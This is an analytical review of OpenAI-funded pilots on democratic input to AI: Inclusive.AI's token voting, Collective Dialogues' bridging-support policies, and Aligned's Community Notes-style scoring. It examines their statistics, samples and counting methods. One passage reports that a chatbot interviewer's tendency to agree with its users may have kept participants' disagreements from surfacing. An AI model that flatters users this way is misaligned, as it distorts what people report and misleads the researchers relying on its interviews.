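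The 2026 paper analyses votes from 177 people in the second round, six fewer than the 2023 report included, and does not explain the difference. Researchers often drop participants for good reasons, such as an unfinished survey. But the paper repeats the report's percentages for age, sex, education and AI use unchanged, so they cannot exactly describe the smaller group.

The 2026 paper also calls the participants "177 US internet users" in its introduction, then reports that half of them were from the Global South. Its results table lists 102 of the 177 (58%) in the Global South round. *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, a press release from Penn State, the lead author's university, refers to "177 participants from around the world", which fits these figures much better. The team's later study of political videos describes its sample as "114 US internet users", so the phrase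 may have been copied from one manuscript into the other. The error is small, but a reader who sees only the introduction will take the results for American opinion.

### How people divided their tokens

Participants in the first round were in the Global South, including Nigeria, and those in the second were blind Americans. The table shows the average share of their tokens that participants put on each of the four options, rounded to whole percentages.

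| Round and rules | People | Keep current model | Use extra information | Track preferences | Add flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal | 26 | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Global South, weighted, equal | 27 | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Global South, weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind Americans, quadratic, equal | 20 | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
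| Blind Americans, quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind Americans, weighted, equal | 18 | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Blind Americans, weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

Tracking users' preferences had the highest average in all four Global South groups. Of the four groups of blind Americans, three ranked flags or tags first and one ranked tracking first. Perhaps explicit tags appeal to people who cannot easily check a picture by eye, though the experiment did not test this. Keeping the current model had little support, with between 5% and 16% of the tokens, compared with the 25% expected from random allocation.

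Each row should add up to 100%, but most fall short. The largest gap is in the Global South group with quadratic voting and a 20/80 distribution, where 16% of the tokens are missing. Some people may not have voted, and the authors may have counted them as zeros. Scaling every row up to 100% does not change which option leads.

The paper also gives standard deviations, which measure how much people within a group differed. If everyone had put all their tokens on one option, the standard deviation for an option with a 32% average would be about 47 percentage points. For tracking in the Global South groups, it was about 21. So most people split their tokens, even under weighted voting, where splitting is poor strategy. One participant said that dividing the votes made it possible to weigh each option's strengths and weaknesses. People seem to have used their tokens to describe their opinions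 rather than to influence the outcome, which is reasonable in a pilot that could not bind OpenAI.

### Did the voting method change how people voted?

Sharma and colleagues used a multivariate analysis of variance to test whether the four averages, taken together, differed between voting methods. The averages differed significantly in the Global South round (p = 0.022) but not among blind Americans (p = 0.37). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. Whether tokens were equal or split 20/80 made no significant difference in either round (p = 0.63 and p = 0.40).

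The effect was modest. The test statistic, Pillai's trace, runs from 0 to 1 here. It was 0.11 in the Global South round, where chance alone would produce about 0.04, and 0.058 among blind Americans, where chance would produce about 0.054.

Nearly all of the difference in the Global South came from the option to use extra information, which received 15% of tokens under quadratic voting and 27% under weighted voting. The gap is similar after scaling the rows to 100%. In theory, quadratic voting should lead people to spread their tokens more evenly, so the least popular option should gain the most. But the current model, the least popular option under weighted voting, kept the same share. In the next round, among blind Americans, the gap for extra information was only about two percentage points. The difference in the Global South may well be due to chance, since the theory doesn't predict it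 and it nearly vanished in the next round.

The discussions are another possible cause. If one participant wrote a convincing post about privacy in a group's forum, several others in that group may have moved tokens away from extra information. The statistical test assumes they decided independently. The team would have needed several forums under each set of rules to separate the effect of the rules from that of the discussions.

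The authors then repeated the analysis with an interaction term, which allows the effect of the token distribution to depend on the voting method. No p-value in either round was still below 0.05. The lowest was 0.08, for the token distribution among blind Americans. The authors call this result significant, although it misses the usual threshold. Because they coded each factor as 0 or 1, this test probably compares only the two weighted groups, 36 people in all. Flags got 41% of the tokens in one of these groups and 22% in the other. This is the most striking contrast in the table, but with so many cells, at least one such contrast would usually appear by chance.

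For the same reason, the interaction term does not refute the result from the Global South. Including it raises the p-value for the voting method to 0.11, but the test then probably compares only the two groups with a 20/80 distribution, which together have 49 people. A sample that small could easily miss a real effect.

### Why the averages are not the result of the vote

Averaging token shares counts every person equally, which most of these ballots did not do. In the earlier example of 25 voters under a 20/80 distribution, the five large holders might put all their tokens on flags and the other twenty might put all theirs on tracking. The average share would then be 20% for flags and 80% for tracking, but flags would win the weighted count and tie with tracking in the quadratic one.

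Giving everyone equal tokens does not fully solve the problem under quadratic voting, because voters who spread their tokens across options get more votes. An option can have the highest average share and still lose, as flags did in the earlier example of ten voters. The average matches the count only under weighted voting with equal tokens, and only if everybody voted. By the averages in the two groups with that setup, tracking won in the Global South with 32% to 25% for extra information, and flags won among blind Americans with 41% to 36% for tracking. The averages for the other six groups show what people wanted, but they do not establish which option won.

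In the 2023 report, Sharma and colleagues state that different voting configurations led to different winning options. This may be true, but each group had different voters, so the winners could have differed even under identical rules. In a group of 18 with two options five percentage points apart, replacing one or two voters could change the result.

An easy way to isolate the effect of the counting method would be to count one group's ballots under both methods. This would show how often the square root changes the winner when opinions stay the same, though not how people adapt to a rule. The team has posted its research data online, so anyone could try this if the data include the individual ballots.

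### What participants wanted from the picture

The chats and forums give some idea of why people voted as they did. Participants as a group did not object to stereotypes outright in either round. Many in the Global South noted that nearly all nurses in their countries are women, so the picture looked accurate to them. An American made a similar argument, saying that 86% of nurses are women, but wanted DALL·E to offer several images to choose from. Others worried that heavy personalization would expose people to fewer cultures or invade their privacy.

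Some reactions appeared in only one round. A participant in the Global South found it odd that the nurse and the CEO stood so close together, and thought it would look normal only if the CEO were a patient. Participants there also tended to accept moderately accurate pictures, while Americans wanted the model either to be accurate or to disclose its mistakes. The design cannot separate the effect of nationality from that of blindness, because every participant in the American round was blind, and people who rely on software to describe a picture have good reason to demand accuracy wherever they live. Sharma and colleagues nonetheless present the contrast as a difference between the two populations.

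The authors also noticed that people gave the chatbot scattered, isolated opinions but disagreed more, and more carefully, with one another. They suggest that the chatbot's tendency to agree with its users may explain this. If so, relying on chatbot interviews alone would miss objections that other participants would raise.

### Which rules felt democratic

Participants rated the process highly. On a seven-point scale, the average was 6.23 for whether the experience was enjoyable or meaningful, and 5.80 for whether they would trust it to reflect public consensus on bias in AI. The percentages behind these averages fit 138 respondents, although there were 177 participants. If about a fifth of the participants skipped these questions, and bored or annoyed people were more likely to skip them, the averages are too high.

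To measure how democratic the process felt, the team adapted questions from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that rates countries' political systems. Some of the questions, such as those about political equality, suit a one-hour online vote, but others do not. For example, participants rated the app on "judicial constraints on the executive". The app had no judges or executive, so it is unclear what they had in mind when they answered.

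Quadratic voting with equal tokens scored highest overall. Its users rated it 4.53 out of 5 for electoral democracy, 4.10 for deliberative democracy and 3.97 for political equality. The combination also scored higher than the separate effects of quadratic voting and equal tokens would predict on giving people a meaningful voice (p = 0.003) and on deliberative democracy (p = 0.033).

Participants' ratings of quadratic voting were mixed. People who used it rated the process as fairer than people who used weighted voting did, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.037), but rated it about 0.2 points lower on participatory democracy (p = 0.044) and civil liberties (p = 0.022). They also rated it lower on liberal democracy and judicial constraints and higher on political equality, but none of these three differences was significant. For political equality, the p-value is 0.068 in the 2023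 report and 0.058 in the 2026 paper, though the coefficient is the same.

No participant tried both methods, so none judged one fairer than the other. The comparison is between ratings from different people, who had also taken part in different discussions.

The number of tests is a bigger problem. The survey had 13 statements about the process and ten aspects of democracy. If the team tested all 23 ratings for an effect of the voting method, the token distribution and the combination of the two, it ran 69 tests. Three or four of these would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if the rules made no difference. The team also correlated the 23 ratings with 18 questions about attitudes to AI, which makes 414 correlations, and about 20 of those would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The p-value of 0.037 for fairness is therefore weak evidence, and so are the p-values for participatory democracy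 and civil liberties.

Several coefficients also have signs that appear to contradict the text. The authors write that people who used quadratic voting were more likely to find the process good at maintaining order, but the coefficient is −0.33, which would normally mean less likely. They also write that equal tokens made the process feel more orderly and more decisive, but those coefficients are −0.31 and −0.43. The signs could be explained if low numbers meant agreement in the data file, but the authors cite an average of 4.12 out of 5 as strong agreement that the process was decisive, which suggests that high numbers meant agreement. Until the authors clear this up, it is safer to ignore the results on order and decisiveness.

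The most convincing results come from comparing equal tokens with the 20/80 distribution. People with the 20/80 distribution gave higher ratings, by almost a full point out of five, when asked whether their distribution could lead to unexpected outcomes (p < 0.001). People with equal tokens gave higher ratings for electoral democracy (p = 0.001). Both results are strong enough that they are unlikely to be due to the number of tests. They are also expected, since each large holder under the 20/80 distribution had 16 times as many tokens as each small holder.

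In its account of the grant programme, OpenAI says the team found that people see a method as more democratic and fair if it shows how strongly people feel and gives everyone an equal say. The experiment supports the part about an equal say but did not test the part about strength of feeling, because people in all four groups could divide their tokens to show how strongly they felt. To test it, the team would have needed a group in which each person simply picked one option.

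### A second experiment, on a presidential debate

In their study of political videos, Sharma and colleagues showed participants GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 US presidential debate and asked whether they found it useful. The other steps and the four sets of rules were the same as in the first experiment.

This time, the 114 participants came from CloudResearch, an online survey panel, and received $30 each. They had to be adults who lived in the United States and used generative AI, but they did not have to belong to an underserved group. About 51% were Democrats and 22% Republicans. The age groups up to 54 add up to 100%, so the study has no data on the opinions of older Americans.

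To help choose the video, the team also interviewed ten journalists and media experts found through personal connections. The interviewees found GPT-4's summary factually accurate but thought it missed the drama of the debate, including the conflicts and personal attacks. The public cared more about facts. The ballot options were to keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a user feedback loop, or analyse the speakers' emotions and sentiment. The table shows the average token shares and the average rating of the voting process out of 5.

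| Rules | People | Keep current model | More specific facts | Feedback loop | Emotions and sentiment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 29 | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 30 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal | 27 | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 28 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% | 3.93 |

More specific facts came first in all four groups, and the analysis of emotions came second. The authors take this as a sign of stable preferences, which is hard to reconcile with their abstract's statement that voting methods significantly influence outcomes. They also write that early adopters, who held 80% of the tokens in two of the groups, narrowed the gap between the feedback loop and the analysis of emotions. But these averages count each person once, however many tokens they have, so the extra tokens cannot have narrowed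 the gap. The people in those groups may have had slightly different opinions.

The makeup of the panel may have affected the results more than the voting rules did. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to vote for specific facts (p = 0.084) and more likely to vote for a feedback loop (p = 0.054). Neither difference is statistically significant, and the study had only 25 Republicans. But if the differences are real, a sample with more Republicans would have given facts a smaller lead under any of the four sets of rules.

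Quadratic voting with unequal tokens got the highest rating, and the combination that did best in the first experiment got the lowest. If answers varied as much as in the first experiment, a gap of 0.28 points between groups of about 30 could easily arise by chance. Still, the ratings don't support the idea that people prefer quadratic voting with equal tokens. One participant liked "the square thing" because it reduced the advantage of anyone who had more tokens. No one has that advantage when tokens are equal, so people may notice the benefit of quadratic voting most when tokens are unequal.

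On more specific questions, people who had quadratic voting or equal tokens were less worried about unexpected outcomes, especially those who had both. Equal tokens also raised ratings of political equality by 0.81 points (p < 0.001). The abstract attributes this gain to quadratic voting, but the coefficient in the text is for equal tokens.

In a preprint of the study, Sharma and colleagues make the same claim as in the 2026 paper, that quadratic voting gave marginalized people more influence than one person, one vote did. This experiment cannot support that claim either, and it did not specifically recruit marginalized people.

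### What the two experiments support together

Both experiments suggest that giving voters unequal numbers of tokens makes a vote feel less equal and less predictable. The effects were large in both, and they held for people the team knew and for strangers from a panel, on two unrelated topics. But the same group of researchers ran both experiments on the same software with similar questions, so neither independently confirms the other.

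The case for quadratic voting is weaker. People in the first experiment found it fairer but rated it slightly lower on liberal democracy. In the second, the authors report that it strengthened perceptions of liberal democracy. Neither experiment shows that it protects minorities, because the team didn't identify a minority with a strong preference and check whether it won more often under quadratic voting.

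The voting rules also had little visible effect on which option people favoured. In 11 of the 12 groups across both experiments, the option with the highest average share was the same as in most other groups with the same question and kind of participants. Results differed more clearly between the two rounds of the first experiment, where people in the Global South favoured tracking and blind Americans mostly favoured flags. The comparison is rough because the groups were small, but it suggests that who is recruited can matter at least as much as which of these voting methods is used.

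Some participants in both experiments doubted that developers would act on the votes. These doubters seem to have been a minority in the first experiment, where 81% of those who answered agreed or strongly agreed that their contributions would be used appropriately. One disabled participant was "skeptical that developers will do the right thing", and expected them to find the needs of disabled people too much work. The 2023 report and the 2026 paper word this comment differently, and only the later version mentions commercial needs, so the gist of such quotes is more reliable than the exact wording. In the second experiment, some Republicans and independents asked for transparency about what developers do after a vote. Sharma and colleagues propose government guidelines to make developers comply, and audits to check whether they have.

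## Collective Dialogues: policies that needed support in every group

Inclusive.AI tried to protect minorities by changing how much a vote counted. The Collective Dialogues team gave everyone one vote, but measured support separately in each group of the public and looked for policies with strong support in all of them. The idea comes from peace negotiations, where mediators look for points that every side can accept. Andrew Konya, one of the team's four members, co-founded Remesh, whose software the United Nations has used since 2020 for online dialogues in countries such as Libya and Yemen.

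*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team asked Americans how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. The team held three online dialogues on each subject. Participants contributed ideas in the first, criticised a draft policy in the second, and voted on the final version in the third.

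### The first dialogue and the missing votes

Participants gave their age, sex, party and other details, then read an introduction to AI assistants and the topic under discussion. They then typed answers to open questions, such as what the AI should do when doctors disagree about a vaccine. They also said whether they agreed with some of the other participants' answers, and picked the better answer in each of several pairs. In live sessions, they then saw what share of the group agreed with them.

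With hundreds of people in a session, nobody can read every answer. The first two dialogues each had 250 to 300 participants, but each run of the process produced around 5,000 answers and nearly 100,000 votes, or at most about 20 votes per answer. Remesh's software estimated the missing votes by combining a language model, which can recognise when two answers make the same point, with a statistical model of which participants tend to vote alike. For example, if a participant wants the AI to link to its sources, and most people who want this also like an answer recommending the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) website, the software predicts that the participant will like that answer too.

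The predictions matter most for small groups. If 20 people vote on an answer and a quarter of the participants are Republicans, only about five of those votes come from Republicans, so the estimate for their party is mostly guesswork. In a screenshot from the vaccine dialogue, the software estimated 55% support both for an answer that refers people to the CDC and for one that says the AI should avoid the topic altogether. If both estimates are right, at least a tenth of the participants agree with both answers. Some people do agree with contradictory statements, but prediction errors could also explain the overlap. Such errors affect which ideas get into the draft but not the final results, because participants in the third dialogue voted directly on the clauses.

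### The lowest support in any group

The team ranked the answers by bridging support. For each answer, this was the share of people who agreed with it in whichever group on a list agreed least.

Suppose a public consists of one group of 80 people and another of 20. Rule A is supported by 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, and Rule B by 65% of each. Rule A wins an ordinary count by 76 supporters to 65, but Rule B has more bridging support, at 65% to Rule A's 20%.

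Konya and colleagues point out that this measure ignores the size of the groups and that the least supportive one dominates it completely. If the smaller group had two members instead of 20, its opposition would count just as much. They therefore suggest a more flexible formula, a weighted average of the groups' support in which each group has the weight

e^(α(*b* − *a*)) × *s*^β

Here *a* is the group's support, *b* is the lowest support in any group, and *s* is the group's share of the population. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives total support. Raising α shifts weight to the least supportive group until only that group counts. Setting α to 0 and β to ½ weights each group by the square root of its size, much as quadratic voting counts tokens.

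| Measure | Rule A (90% and 20%) | Rule B (65% and 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Total support | 76% | 65% |
| Groups weighted by the square root of their size | 67% | 65% |
| Lowest support in any group | 20% | 65% |

The pilot judged each policy only by its support in the group that liked it least. That suits a peace deal, which can collapse if one side walks out. It's harder to justify for a chatbot's rules on minor injuries, where avoiding one group's displeasure may mean choosing a rule that fewer people want overall.

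### From answers to a policy

GPT-4 summarised the answers with the highest bridging support and turned them into policy clauses. For each clause, it then rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the best supporting answer implied it, and the software multiplied this rating by the answer's bridging support. For example, a clause about linking to reputable sources scored 0.48 because its rating was 0.8 and its best supporting answer had 60% bridging support. GPT-4 usually produced 30 to 40 clauses, and the team picked 7 to 15 of them by hand.

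The prompt gave GPT-4 two example clauses to imitate. One called for accurate, well-sourced information, and the other for help with political topics without persuading the user. Many clauses in the final policies also call for good sources and neutrality. Participants suggested these things, but the examples may have made them more prominent. The team could have checked this by running the same answers through a prompt with different examples.

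Experts then edited the draft. The team found them through personal networks, and they included doctors, medical researchers, UN staff and people who had taken part in earlier bipartisan dialogues on vaccines. When doctors noticed that the medical draft did not define "trusted sources", one supplied a ranking, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. The team added the ranking as a clause, which made the policy clearer, but only 64% of the public supported the clause in the final vote, one of the lowest results for any clause.

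In the second dialogue, participants read the edited draft, raised concerns and gave reasons for and against it. The team revised the text and compiled the most popular reasons on each side into a statement for voters to read in the third dialogue. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers had a lot of influence because they wrote the background material, chose the experts and decided which criticisms to act on.

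### Recruiting 1,500 people for $12,000

All participants came from Prolific and earned $12 to $15 an hour.

| Subject | First dialogue | Second dialogue | Final vote | Cost of recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 250 | 250 | 1,000 | $12,000 |
| Wars and conflicts | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | $9,651 |
| Vaccines | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | $9,544 |

About 90% of the people recruited for each dialogue finished it. Each run cost $6 to $8 per person, so the team could afford far more participants than most other pilots could.

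The team used Prolific's tools to balance the samples against the US census, and the samples matched adult Americans to within five percentage points on age, sex and party. They matched less well on other traits. In the sample for medical advice, 7% were Hispanic, compared with 19% of adults, and 41% had no religion, compared with 24%. The largest gap was in attitudes to AI: 26% of the sample were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52% of adults in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey.

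### Results of the final vote

Participants voted on each clause and then on the policy as a whole. The table shows support for the whole policies, and its last column gives the lowest support in any of 19 groups, which the team defined by age, sex, religion, race, education and party.

| Policy | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Lowest of 19 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% | 70% |
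| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% | 72% |

OpenAI reports that all the guidelines had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans. This claim covers the three complete policies, not each clause, and the lowest figure is 72% itself. Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95% across the whole sample. A clause with 63% overall must have had 63% or less in at least one of these groups.

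The parties differed most on vaccines, by 15 points, but a large majority of Republicans still supported the policy. On medical advice, men and women differed more than the parties did, with 80% of men and 70% of women in favour. This 10-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of about 1,000, but the paper does not explain it. A team that looked only for partisan divisions would have missed it.

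The policies on all three subjects included a clause saying that the policy should change as new issues arise and AI improves. Support for it was 74% in the medical policy, 92% in the policy on wars and 88% in the policy on vaccines, an average of 85%. The wording differed slightly each time, which may account for some of the spread. The clause shows that people did not want permanent rules, but it doesn't specify who should update them, how often, or whether the public would vote again.

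Asking participants about each clause first may have raised support slightly. In each final vote, more people supported the policy after going through it clause by clause than before. Konya and colleagues see this as evidence that participants reconsidered their views. They may have, but people who have just approved ten clauses in a row may also feel they should approve the whole policy.

### The result depends on the list of groups

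The team asked participants about their attitudes to AI but did not use them to define groups. Support for the medical policy was 87% among people who were more excited than concerned about AI, 78% among those who felt both equally, and 54% among those who were more concerned. Counting these as groups would have lowered the policy's bridging support from 70% to 54%.

The same figures suggest that the total is too high. Weighting the three attitudes by their shares in Pew's poll lowers support for the medical policy from 75% to about 66%. Konya and colleagues make a similar calculation and warn that true support could be up to 10 points lower than they measured. The correction assumes that Prolific participants who are worried about AI think like worried people elsewhere.

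Recruitment also limited which groups could be on the list. The team wanted at least 100 people in each group so that the percentages would be reasonably reliable. Hispanic people made up only 7% of the sample, or about 70 people in a vote of 1,000, and the team's racial groups were white, Black and "other". Hispanic people, who are about a fifth of American adults, were therefore not counted separately, even though the measure was meant to give every group a say.

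This would matter more if the minimum decided which rules passed. In the pilot, the team used it to select answers for the first draft and to describe the final result. In a 2024 talk, *Collective Alignment*, OpenAI product manager Teddy Lee raised the possibility of requiring a minimum level of support in every demographic group as well as a majority. The pilot team introduced a pass mark in a later study of chatbots and mental health, *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024). They kept only items with over 75% support overall and over 66% in every group, thresholds they call somewhat arbitrary. Six of the eleven clauses in the pilot's medical policy had less than 75% support overall and would have failed. The later study also added excitement about AI to the characteristics used to group participants.

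### The people who wanted no restrictions

According to OpenAI, a small group in every session felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. The majority outvoted them every time.

Bridging support did not protect people who rejected every restriction, because they were not one of the 19 groups. Suppose that 10% of Democrats, 10% of Independents and 10% of Republicans reject every restriction, and everyone else accepts a particular one. That restriction would have 90% support in each party and appear to have broad consensus. Software that sorts people by how they vote could identify the 10% who object. But if the organisers counted them as a group, every restriction would have bridging support near zero, and a tenth of the public could block them all. Someone has to choose which minorities get that power, because the formula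 does not specify which groups to count.

These people also could not show on the ballot that they cared more than others. Quadratic voting across all the clauses would have let them concentrate their votes on the restriction they minded most. Their arguments may not have reached voters either, because the statement for the third dialogue contained the reasons most participants agreed with.

Whether people who opposed a policy had a fair complaint depends on the policy. Under the policy on wars, which 90% supported, the AI should refuse to give information on explosives that could be used to hurt people. A majority has good reason to insist on a rule that protects others. The medical policy, under which the AI should not offer a diagnosis in response to general medical questions, had only 63% support. It mainly affects the person asking, so a company could let adults switch it off, but the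 process was meant to find one policy for everybody.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much harder test of the team's method. From April to July 2024, Konya and others used it with more than 100 people who work for peace organisations in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, then a joint one with about 120 participants. The organisers did not want to turn anyone away to make the numbers equal, and bridging support was useful because a side with 30 people has the same influence on the minimum as one with 60.

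The organisers also added a second method for selecting statements, based on Community Notes, and kept any statement that passed either method. They did this because, with many groups on the list, one wrong prediction about a single group can eliminate a good idea.

Native speakers compared statements that GPT-4 had written from prompts in English, Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic. They didn't know which prompt had produced which statement, but always preferred those from prompts in their own language. In the joint dialogue, Google Translate converted each statement as participants wrote it. The organisers warned participants about translation errors and had native speakers check the final versions.

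All five demands to world leaders had at least 90% support on every side, and the participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Of five further statements to people in the region, the least popular called for an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion, and it had at least 84% support on every side. These results are impressive in the middle of a war, but the participants had already chosen to work for peace. Konya and colleagues say that the results do not represent Israelis and Palestinians in general. They note that the West Bank and Gaza have no nationally representative online panel, and suggest holding the final vote by telephone and in person.

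Remesh and Prolific have also worked together on CIP's *Global Dialogues*, which collect opinions about AI from many countries.

### Agreement on substance or on general wording?

Rules may win support in every group because they contain little that anyone could object to. According to OpenAI's transcript of Demo Day, the team said it did not know whether its first result reflected a good process or just an uncontroversial subject, and promised to try more divisive ones. It tested the process on vaccines, and Konya and colleagues conclude from the 72% support among Republicans that the process can bridge divides even on a divisive issue.

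Much of the vaccine policy avoids the questions that divide Americans about vaccines. Its most popular clauses include one telling the AI to suggest seeing a medical professional (94% support) and one telling it to reveal its sources (92%). Someone who refuses all vaccines can accept both. A clause on what to do when there is no medical consensus, which is closer to the dispute, got 64%. Support for the medical policy's clauses varied in a similar way, from 81% for reminding users that the AI is not a doctor to 65% for giving instructions for urgent treatment such as CPR.

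Some quite specific rules were popular, though, when the harm they addressed was obvious. In the policy on wars, 94% supported a ban on revealing personal details that could endanger someone in a conflict, and 91% supported a ban on producing fake news or evidence.

The team's later work supports part of the criticism. In the mental-health study, the public voted on what a chatbot should achieve, such as helping a user avoid impulsive actions, and seven experts worked out the rules for achieving it. The three sets of goals had 96% to 98% support, compared with 76% for a mental-health policy from the earlier process. Konya and colleagues conclude that "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies". They see this as an advantage, because people who share a goal may disagree about a rule only because they predict different effects. But the difficult choices then pass to the experts.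 Nearly everyone wants a suicidal user to be safe, but they disagree about whether the chatbot should keep talking or send the person to a human. After the dialogues with peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues acknowledged that ranking by agreement may favour "anodyne" statements over ones concrete enough to be useful.

Konya and three other researchers have since tested a related suspicion, that vague statements win broader support because each side can read them its own way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by asking many raters whether a rule permits each of a set of concrete cases. If a share *x* say yes, the case scores 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.64 when they split 80 to 20, and 1 when they split evenly. The rule's ambiguity is the average score over all the cases.

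Human raters are expensive, so the researchers mostly used language models to write the cases and rate them. They applied the measure to four discussions on Polis, one about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, and found that ambiguous statements did not consistently have more bridging support. In a British experiment in which small groups rated AI-written compromises, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed.

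The evidence is limited because the simulated raters' scores correlated at only 0.48 with real people's on 20 rules about speech at universities, and Dong and colleagues did not check the scores against real people's on the Polis statements. Still, it counts against the idea that vagueness wins over opponents. It doesn't settle whether blandness does, because a statement such as "The AI is not a doctor" can be clear without addressing the hard question. A better test would take a hard question, such as whether a chatbot should ever advise a parent against a recommended vaccine, put opposing answers on the same ballot, and see whether any of them had majority support in every group.

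## Aligned and Recursive Public: votes sorted by opinion group

The Collective Dialogues team had to decide in advance which groups to count, and its list did not include people who opposed every restriction. Aligned and Recursive Public instead used software to group participants by viewpoint, which it inferred from their votes. Both asked participants to agree or disagree with short statements and looked for statements that people with different viewpoints accepted. Aligned recruited from a paid panel, while Recursive Public sent an open invitation through its organisers' networks.

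### Aligned: 680 people and 30 guidelines

Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) report in *Aligned* that Energize AI's tests with 680 participants produced a "constitution" of 30 guidelines with 93% overall support. A constitution here is a written list of principles for a model to follow.

The code that Energize AI (2023) published for choosing the guidelines can download participants' demographic details from Prolific, so at least some of the 680 came from that panel. The scoring ignores these details, such as age and party. The only thing it considers about the people who liked a guideline is how they rated other guidelines.

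Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI Grant Program Updates* describes a process in which participants propose and rate guidelines, the team tests whether each one can steer a model's behaviour, and the software picks those with diverse support. The team publishes the constitution with the support figures and keeps it open to revision. According to an attendee's unsigned notes, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an AI first rewrote each proposal to avoid partisan language. This may have helped people judge an idea without guessing which side it came from, but it also meant they were rating the AI's version of the proposal.

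### How Community Notes discounts a shared viewpoint

OpenAI had listed Community Notes, the model for Aligned's scoring, among its inspirations in the call for applications. Users of Twitter, now X, rate one another's notes on misleading posts as helpful or not. If the site simply counted ratings, the larger political camp could choose whichever notes suited it. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the alternative that Twitter developed, under the feature's original name. The software predicts every rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, from four parts:

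predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is a general average, which reflects how readily people approve of anything.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's own term. It is high for lenient raters and low for strict ones.
- *i*ₙ is the statement's own term.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are hidden viewpoint scores for the rater and the statement. If they have the same sign, their product raises the prediction, and if they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

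The viewpoint scores have no preset meaning. The software adjusts all the numbers until its predictions come close to the actual ratings, and in American data the scores may end up resembling a line from left to right. It also penalizes large numbers, five times more heavily in the first three parts than in the viewpoint scores, so it attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint. The term *i*ₙ then measures the approval that shared viewpoint does not explain, and it determines whether a statement passes.

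Suppose 80 participants belong to one camp and 20 to another, and they rate two statements.

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the larger camp | 100% | 85% |
| Approval in the smaller camp | 30% | 85% |
| Approval overall | 86% | 85% |
| Statement's viewpoint score | 0.35 | 0 |
| Statement's own term | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The last two rows assume that the larger camp has a viewpoint score of +1 and the smaller one −1, that the general average is 0.4, and that all raters are equally lenient. For statement A, 0.4 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ must equal 1 and 0.4 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ must equal 0.3, so *i*ₙ = 0.25 and *f*ₙ = 0.35. Both camps like statement B equally, so its viewpoint score *f*ₙ is zero and its own term *i*ₙ is 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45. A is just ahead in a plain count, but only B passes, because Aligned's cutoff for the own term was 0.375.

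In this example, the size of the camps does not affect the own term. In practice it has some effect, because the software estimates the viewpoint scores from the ratings, and the larger camp supplies more ratings. The penalties also pull all the numbers towards zero.

### Aligned's three tests

In Energize AI's code, a guideline can enter the constitution only if it has an own term above 0.375, at least five ratings, and approval from at least 80% of the people who rated it. Because of the 80% minimum, average support for the 30 guidelines that entered, which was 93%, was bound to be high, however much people disagreed about the rest.

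Five ratings is a very low minimum. If 70% of all participants would support a guideline, there is a 53% chance that at least four out of five randomly chosen raters approve of it, which is enough to pass the third test. The first test adds little protection, because the code's penalty on a guideline's own term grows in proportion to the number of ratings. The test is therefore no more conservative for a guideline with five ratings than for one with 500. The problem is smaller for guidelines that many people rated.

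A guideline's own term is also relative to the overall level of approval. If every participant approved of every guideline, the software would divide the credit equally among the general average, the raters and the guidelines. Each would get about 0.32, and no guideline would pass the cutoff. The method finds guidelines that stand out from the others, which is useful for choosing 30 from a long list, but the cutoff is hard to interpret as a level of public support.

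In the notes, the attendee asks whether Aligned adjusts for minorities or just counts votes. Under the 80% rule, any group with more than a fifth of the raters can block a guideline if its members vote together. Smaller groups depend on the viewpoint score, and each person has only one score. If that score measures where people fall between left and right, and blind participants are spread evenly across that range, the software will treat their shared objection to a guideline as unrelated individual objections.

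### Does the method work outside the group of raters?

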